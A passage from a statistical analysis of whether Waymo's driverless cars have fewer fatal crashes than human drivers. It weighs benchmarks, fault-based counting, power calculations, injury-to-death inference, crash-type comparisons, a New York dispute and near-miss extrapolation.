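| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer |
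|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all roads, 2013 | 1.09 | 2.96 | 43% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, all roads, 2024 | 1.69 | 4.59 | 16% |
| Passenger vehicles in fatal crashes, no motorways, 2022 | 2.23 | 6.05 | 6% |

The benchmark in the last row most closely matches Waymo's driving. Waymo's cars were in 67 percent fewer fatal crashes than this benchmark predicts, but with only two such crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 96 percent fewer to 19 percent more, so the reduction narrowly falls short of statistical significance.

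The result is so close to the threshold that it depends on details of the benchmark. The benchmark of 2.23 is a national figure for a deadly year. If the right figure were 10 percent lower, the chance would be 9 percent, and if it were 10 percent higher, the chance would be 4 percent and Waymo would pass. Waymo has published fatal-crash benchmarks for the areas where it operates, which suit this purpose better than any national rate. It would pass only if the local benchmark were above 2.32. If the third serious crash also turned out to be fatal, the chance would rise to 15 percent with the 2.23 benchmark.

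The result also depends on when the count stops. Suppose the fleet has kept driving 50 million miles a quarter in the five areas and the Dallas crash is its only fatal one since June. Against the benchmark of 2.23, Waymo would have failed the test at the end of June, passed it in late July after another 11 million miles, failed it again on the night of the Dallas crash, and passed it in mid-November. An analyst who could choose the date could report either result. Stopping at the first pass would also make a false positive more likely, as it does when a developer keeps extending a test.

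Even a clear pass would apply only to the pooled record of many software releases, not to the current one.

A lower death rate also would not show that the driving software was the only cause. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could die in a crash. Driving empty is a real safety benefit because no occupant can die, but it would lower the death rate even if the software drove exactly like a person.

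### Counting only the crashes that Waymo caused

Many people would object to counting these crashes against Waymo, because its car was standing still in the San Francisco crash and an SUV had already hit the man in the Dallas crash. According to published accounts, no driverless Waymo has caused a fatal crash.

Under that rule, Waymo's record has no events, and the human benchmark must also exclude blameless vehicles. An average fatal crash involves about 1.5 vehicles. If one driver causes each crash, human drivers on the same kind of streets would have caused about four fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and their chance of causing none is 2 percent. Waymo would then pass. Comparing its zero with the full 2.23 would reduce the chance to 0.2 percent, but that would be a mistake because the human figure would still include blameless vehicles.

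The 2 percent figure is uncertain because drivers do not cause every fatal crash. If pedestrians or cyclists caused a quarter of them, human drivers would be expected to cause only three over this distance, and the chance of none would be 5 percent. A proper benchmark would require assigning blame in thousands of human crashes by the same standard as Waymo's. But the evidence is unequal, because a Waymo records its surroundings in detail, while police investigating a human crash often have to rely on survivors' accounts.

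Blame can also be harder to assign than it was in these three crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. It found only one crash among the 78 in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might have been partly responsible. But some of the Waymos had stopped where they should not have, and a few may have braked for no reason. A driver who hits a stopped car from behind is usually legally at fault, even if a human driver would never have stopped there.

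A car can contribute to a crash without being touched, as happened in one of the 78. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. About two minutes later an SUV swung around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Even if they had died, Waymo's comparison would have excluded the crash, because nothing hit the Waymo and because it happened on a motorway. Waymo excludes crashes in which its car was not touched because police databases leave out human-driven vehicles that nothing touched. This treats human-driven and autonomous cars alike, but it could hide a danger that is more common among autonomous cars.

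Counting only the crashes a fleet causes also leaves out any lives the fleet saves by avoiding crashes that others start. In the Chandler reconstructions, Waymo's software avoided 82 percent of such crashes when they were simulated. For its injury results, Waymo counts every crash in which its car is hit, whoever was at fault, and says that fault is a legal question.

The larger problem is that anyone choosing between the rules already knows which one favours Waymo. If the first two fatal crashes had clearly been the software's fault, few of Waymo's supporters would have proposed counting only the crashes it was to blame for. Either rule could be fair if an analyst chose it in advance and applied it to human drivers too. For the existing record, the sensible choice is the rule Waymo already uses for injuries, which leaves the chance at 6 percent.

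### When Waymo could show a difference

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths. It says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in the areas where it operates. It plans to publish the benchmarks and methods first, wait until a power calculation indicates that it could detect a difference, and then run the test and publish the result.

The waiting time depends on how much safer the cars are. The next table uses the exact test from earlier, with 95 percent confidence, 80 percent power and the benchmark of 2.23. One forecast keeps the fleet at 50 million miles a quarter. The other assumes that its mileage doubles every year, as it roughly did between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Boing Boing cited a figure of just over 2 million miles a week in mid-2025.

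| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed | Fatal crashes allowed | Date at a constant pace | Date if mileage doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282 million | 2 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Two-thirds | 410 million | 4 | March 2027 | January 2027 |
| 50% | 872 million | 12 | Mid-2029 | Early 2028 |
| 20% | 6.3 billion | 121 | 2056 | End of 2030 |

If the true reduction is close to the 67 percent in the record so far, Waymo could have enough miles within months to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. If the cars are only twice as safe as human drivers, it will take until 2028 or 2029. The record does not yet show which is true. A fleet only 20 percent safer would take far longer, and its cars would be in about 112 fatal crashes before then.

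The constant pace may be closer to the truth than the doubling. Hubbard describes a sluggish summer in California, followed by a record September with about 357,000 rides a week. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from motorways in November after its cars entered work zones, and that the company paused motorway rides in every market. The pause could slow the company's expansion, although it does not directly reduce the mileage in the table, which covers other roads. It also means that any finding about deaths will not apply to motorways for some time.

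Waymo's plan to publish its methods before testing is a good safeguard, but all the dates above include miles that the fleet has already driven, and the deaths in those miles are already known. A developer who had committed years ago to the test in the first row, 282 million miles with two fatal crashes allowed, would have finished it in late July 2026, about two weeks before the Dallas crash, and probably passed. Choosing the same test today would prove little, because the developer would already know how many fatal crashes occurred in those miles.

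A cleaner test would fix the benchmark, the rule for counting deaths and the distance in advance, and then count only new miles and deaths. Testing for a two-thirds reduction this way would take 410 million miles, or about two years at the present pace. The fleets of 2016 would have needed far longer.

### Koopman's twenty years

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, made a much more pessimistic estimate when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he assumed that each ride covered five to seven miles and that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo would then need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take 23 years at five miles a ride, or 13 million miles a year, and 16.5 years at seven miles a ride. Koopman rounded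 the result to 20 years.

Koopman's arithmetic was right, but the fleet has since grown. By mid-2026 Waymo was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Dallas Express' *Waymo’s Robotaxi Problem Is Getting Harder To Ignore* (2026). With ten times as many rides, the same calculation gives two years instead of 20. Koopman also counted only miles with a paying passenger. Miles driven empty belong in the total too, because an empty car can still kill pedestrians and people driving other cars. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet probably passed 300 million miles in August 2026.

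However, the fleet had a death before it reached that distance. Faster growth shortens the time needed to reach a given distance, but it also brings the first death sooner. With three fatal crashes, Koopman's benchmark requires 775 million miles, which the fleet would reach around the end of 2028 if there were no fourth.

His benchmark was also too strict because it counted fatal crashes instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. At the national rate of 1.69 such vehicles per 100 million miles, a fleet with three fatal crashes needs 459 million miles instead of 775 million to show a lower rate than human drivers.

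Several of Koopman's objections still stand because they do not depend on the size of the fleet. He pointed out that the calculation assumes no software update introduces a new defect, which he considered unrealistic. The school-bus recall and the work-zone problems have not weakened that argument. He also noted that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so matching it is a modest achievement for a new car with no human driver.

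Koopman also dismissed Waymo's statements that it was already saving lives as hype. The evidence is better now than when he wrote. Waymo's fleet has had two fatal crashes, compared with the six expected from a close benchmark, and a much safer fleet would probably produce a result like this. The evidence is still not enough to establish that deaths have fallen, as Waymo concedes in its own position on statistical significance. Koopman's doubts about other companies are harder to answer, because most of them have not published the mileage needed for a test.

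### Miles with a human supervisor

Some companies have records of another kind, from cars in which a person watches the road and can take over. Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to pay attention. Robotaxi tests with a safety driver on board also produce supervised miles.

A death rate from supervised miles reflects both the software and the person supervising it. Suppose one system would cause a fatal crash every million miles if left alone, and its drivers prevent 99 of every 100. The result is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, about the same as ordinary human driving. Another system might cause one every 10 million miles alone, with drivers who prevent nine out of ten. Its supervised rate would be the same, although without a driver the first system would be ten times as deadly. More supervised miles would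 measure the combined rate more precisely, but they would not show how safe either system is without a driver.

Safety drivers can also fail to prevent a crash, or can cause one. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe with a safety driver behind the wheel. In January 2026 a safety driver for May Mobility, a smaller operator, fell asleep in Atlanta with a hand resting on the steering wheel. The hand stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant, a type of crash that a driverless car could not have had.

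Drivers also choose when to switch such a system on. If they use it mainly on motorways and in good weather, its miles will be easier than average, and if they take over whenever the traffic looks difficult, its record will leave out the hardest miles. Counting rules can only partly correct for this. Federal reporting covers crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, and Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as automated even if the supervisor had taken over at the last moment to avoid it. Under either rule, the number of fatal crashes that supervisors prevented remains unknown.

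Supervised miles can show whether a person is safer driving with the system than without it, which matters to anyone buying such a car. Testing whether the software alone is safer than human drivers requires driverless miles. Tesla has a small robotaxi service in Austin, but Understanding AI found that the company redacts almost everything important in its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened.

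## Whether fewer injuries imply fewer deaths

Waymo's fleet has been in too few fatal crashes to show whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do, but it has been in many crashes with lesser injuries. Testing for a difference in more common events takes fewer miles, because the power of a Poisson test depends on how many events human drivers would have over the same distance. The table shows this for four outcomes at 95 percent confidence. The human rate for fatal crashes is the national benchmark used above, and Waymo publishes the other three human rates for the areas where it drives. The last column assumes that the fleet has half the human rate and that the test has 80 percent power.

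| Vehicles in crashes with | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without such a crash | Miles needed at half the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | 2.23 | 134 million | 872 million |
| A serious injury or a death | 21 | 14 million | 93 million |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 161 | 1.9 million | 12 million |
| Any reported injury | 377 | 0.8 million | 5.2 million |

After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 94 percent fewer airbag crashes and 86 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, both statistically significant. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have a 30 percent chance of having none.

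Getting from injuries to deaths requires one more number, the share of injury crashes that kill someone:

fatal-crash rate = injury-crash rate × share of injury crashes that are fatal

If the share of injury crashes that are fatal is the same for the fleet as for human drivers, an 82 percent cut in injury crashes means an 82 percent cut in fatal ones. If the fleet's injury crashes are 5.6 times as likely to kill as human drivers' are, fatal crashes do not fall. Kusano and colleagues warned in 2023 that severe crashes often differ in character from minor ones, so autonomous vehicles could affect the two differently.

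### The injury records

Waymo's injury figures cover the same 271.3 million driverless miles as its record of deaths and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Human drivers don't report all their crashes to the police, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes, and correcting for this raises the human benchmark for injuries by nearly half. Without that correction, the reduction in injuries would be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no correction for the other two outcomes, so any unreported human crashes would make its advantage look smaller than it is.

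The serious-injury count could err in the other direction. Waymo requests a police report only if its own initial report to NHTSA listed a serious injury or a death. If Waymo first listed a crash as moderate and the police later recorded it as serious, Waymo's count would omit it, but the benchmark would include a similar crash by a human driver.

IIHS, which US insurers fund, approached under-reporting differently. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. They judged that 22 percent of the crashes would have been reported. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That rate was 68 percent below the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence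 interval of 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent below the human rate.

That is almost the same as the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports, although the underlying rates are very different. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, compared with 0.67 and 3.77 in Waymo's data. The two studies differ more on San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found a 76 percent reduction in injury crashes and Waymo found 90 percent. One likely reason is that Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars mostly drive, while Teoh and colleagues use a human rate for the whole urban area.

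Neither study removes the effect of empty cars. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, and 81 percent of crashes involving empty cars caused no injury, compared with 55 percent when the car was occupied. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good reason to think empty cars explain only part of the reduction.

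### From serious crashes to fatal ones

The institute's data also provide a local check on the fatal-crash benchmark. In the areas and years it studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding motorways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate, although it isn't adjusted to match where Waymo drives.

At this rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles and in 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, so about 10 percent of their serious crashes are fatal. Figures for New York City in City Journal, a policy magazine, give a similar share of 8 percent (252 of 3,188).

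If 10 percent of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal too, its three serious crashes would include 0.3 fatal ones on average, or about 0.1 per 100 million miles. Allowing for chance in the count of three, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.9 fatal crashes. Projecting from injury crashes or airbag crashes instead gives a higher figure of 1.1 fatal crashes.

These projections disagree because the shares differ between Waymo and human drivers. If the human share applied to Waymo, its 183 injury crashes should have included about ten serious ones, and the chance of three or fewer would be under 1 percent. Waymo's injuries therefore seem to be milder than those in human crashes, as well as less frequent.

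According to City Journal, two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, the ones in San Francisco and Tempe. If the true share of serious crashes that are fatal were 10 percent, the chance of at least two fatal crashes among three would be only 3 percent. This suggests that Waymo's serious crashes are deadlier than human ones, but three crashes are too few to tell by how much. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from 9 to 99 percent, and if the count left out two non-fatal serious crashes, the 3 percent would rise to 9.

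More driving will not produce a reliable estimate of the share soon. At its present rate of serious crashes, Waymo would need to drive 2.7 billion miles to record 30 of them. By then, a direct count of deaths would probably have shown whether its vehicles kill fewer people than human drivers do.

The inference can hold even if the shares differ. After three serious crashes, the upper confidence bound is 7.75 expected crashes, or 2.9 per 100 million miles. Multiplying this by the share that are fatal gives an upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes, which is below 2.23 as long as the share is no higher than 78 percent. An assessor who is sure that Waymo's serious crashes are less than seven times as likely to be fatal as human ones can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes.

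This result is stronger than the deaths alone can give, and it rests on a fairly mild assumption. But the data are consistent with a share as high as 99 percent, so an assessor has to defend the assumption by looking at what kinds of crash remain.

### Which kinds of crash remain

Waymo's researchers first compared its crashes with those of human drivers by type in a peer-reviewed paper in 2025, after 56.7 million miles. They divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The pattern is the same in the latest data, which cover nearly five times the distance.

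| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

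Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of them the Waymo is the car in front. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 percent less often, but this reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

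Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, extended the comparison to other companies. Most of them publish no mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Jang took the human drivers' crashes from a national sample of police-reported crashes and the automated vehicles' crashes from reports that companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, including 576 crashes without a driver on board. A language model was used to assign a crash type from each description. To exclude trivial scrapes, Jang applied several definitions of a crash serious enough to report and accepted a difference only if it held under all of them.

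Two differences passed the test. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 23 to 46 percent as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was 19 to 56 percent as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

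The result for turning crashes is less certain. The model's crash types matched the companies' own coded data only 74 percent of the time, and those data could not directly confirm which crashes involved a turn across another vehicle's path. However, NHTSA did find few such crashes when it classified 1,437 crashes of automated cars. About 3 percent were turns across a path, compared with 31 percent rear-end crashes and 1 percent head-on crashes.

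The crashes that remain tend to be of the milder kinds. Teoh and colleagues judged only 20 percent of rear-end crashes serious enough to report, compared with 72 percent of crashes in which one vehicle hit another side-on and 83 percent of head-on crashes. Based on crash type alone, Waymo's injury crashes should be less likely to kill than human drivers' injury crashes.

But crashes of the same type vary in severity, and a rear-end crash can happen at any speed. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour set off the San Francisco crash. The Tempe crash also began with a hit from behind, as did the only simulated Chandler crashes that Waymo's software could neither prevent nor make less severe.

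Head-on crashes are another exception. Human drivers would have had 13 that set off an airbag and Waymo had nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A careful driver cannot always avoid a car that crosses into the wrong lane.

Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, plausibly because its software prevents most of the crashes that its own driving could cause. That would leave many gentle bumps from behind and a few collisions caused by other people's extreme driving. The fleet would then have fewer deaths than human drivers, but the reduction would be smaller than the 95 percent for serious crashes. This explanation fits the record, but the evidence on deaths is only two crashes.

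In Jang's data, someone was injured in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. This adjustment does not correct for differences in when and where occupied cars may travel.

### The New York dispute

In July 2026 a report on New York City appeared to reverse the finding on serious crashes. It came from Open Plans, a group that campaigns on the use of city streets, and a transport research programme at Hunter College. Open Plans' press release, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, warned that driverless taxis might have more serious crashes than the city's professional drivers. The report put Waymo's national rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's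 taxis, Ubers and Lyfts.

The claim rested on 19 crashes. Waymo had three in 220 million miles, or 1.4 per 100 million, and New York's for-hire vehicles had 16 in 1.75 billion miles, or 0.9 per 100 million. Miller quotes the report's description of Waymo's rate as "significantly higher", but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two fleets had the same rate, Waymo would have at least three of the 19 crashes 36 percent of the time. The report's confidence intervals overlapped, and it included the caveat that the rates might be comparable.

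A reply in City Journal identified a more basic error. New York's taxi regulator records only "critical" injuries, which threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. The other figures used broader definitions of a serious injury, and the one for all New York traffic included concussions and fractures. The city as a whole had about 13 serious or fatal crashes for every fatal one, while the for-hire fleet had 16 serious or fatal crashes, 15 of them fatal. If the definitions matched, this would mean that professional drivers almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone.

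The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The current summary in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's early safety record encouraging but says it needs more miles in more conditions.

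The reply's alternative figure is not reliable either. City Journal multiplied the for-hire fleet's 15 fatal crashes by the citywide ratio of 13 serious crashes to each fatal one. This gave an estimate of about 190 serious crashes, which would make Waymo about eight times safer. The estimate assumes that professional drivers have the same ratio as everyone else. The comparison also uses a broader definition of serious injury for New York's crashes than for Waymo's, which makes Waymo look better than it should.

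Two other comparisons in the dispute are more useful. Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 67 percent lower than the 2.15 for New York's for-hire vehicles, and this comparison is based on far more events. For fatal crashes, which are easier to define consistently, both fleets had 0.9 per 100 million miles. Waymo's rate is based on only two fatal crashes, so the equal rates are not evidence that the fleets are equally safe. The fleets also drove on different streets, since Waymo was not carrying passengers in New York, where low speed limits reduce deaths.

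The report is right that professional drivers are a reasonable comparison for a taxi service, but they are a much harder benchmark. A driverless fleet with half the fatal-crash rate of New York's for-hire vehicles would need about 2.3 billion miles to show that it was safer, compared with 872 million against the benchmark for all drivers.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are even more common than injuries. Researchers can extrapolate from near misses to collisions using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods.

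Suppose two vehicles cross the same point at a junction. The shorter the time between the first one leaving and the second arriving, the closer they came to colliding, and a gap of zero is a collision. An analyst might treat every gap under one second as a near miss and measure how far it falls below one second. Call this shortfall y. For many kinds of data, extreme values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the ordinary values look like. The chance that a near miss has a shortfall greater than y is then:

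(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The analyst uses the near misses to estimate σ, which sets the scale, and ξ, which sets how quickly the tail thins out. Setting y to one second then gives the chance that a near miss becomes a collision. Multiplying that chance by the number of near misses per mile gives a collision rate, even if no collision has occurred.

The result is very sensitive to ξ. If σ is 0.15 seconds and ξ is close to zero, about one near miss in 790 becomes a collision. With the same σ, the fraction is one in 165 if ξ is 0.1 and one in 59,000 if ξ is −0.1. A few hundred near misses may not be enough to distinguish these values of ξ.

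Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the method on human drivers in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They used gaps between vehicles at junctions with traffic lights to estimate the number of right-angle collisions, then compared the estimates with crash records. At seven of 12 sites, the estimate fell within the 95 percent confidence interval from the records. The estimates were imprecise because the observation periods were short, but a simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation could give estimates as precise as those from four years of crash counts.

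That large reduction assumes that near misses are independent, traffic conditions stay the same, and the threshold is high enough for the formula to apply. Most importantly, it assumes that collisions come from the same process as near misses and differ from them only in degree. Estimating deaths also requires a model of how many collisions are fatal, since a gap of zero seconds can mean a scraped bumper or a fatal impact.

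For autonomous vehicles, the assumption of a single process is the hardest to defend. A human driver who is slow to notice hazards will brake late many times before hitting something, so near misses give warning of a collision. The car in the earlier example, which could not detect a low trailer, might pass thousands of other vehicles at a comfortable distance and then drive into the trailer without braking.
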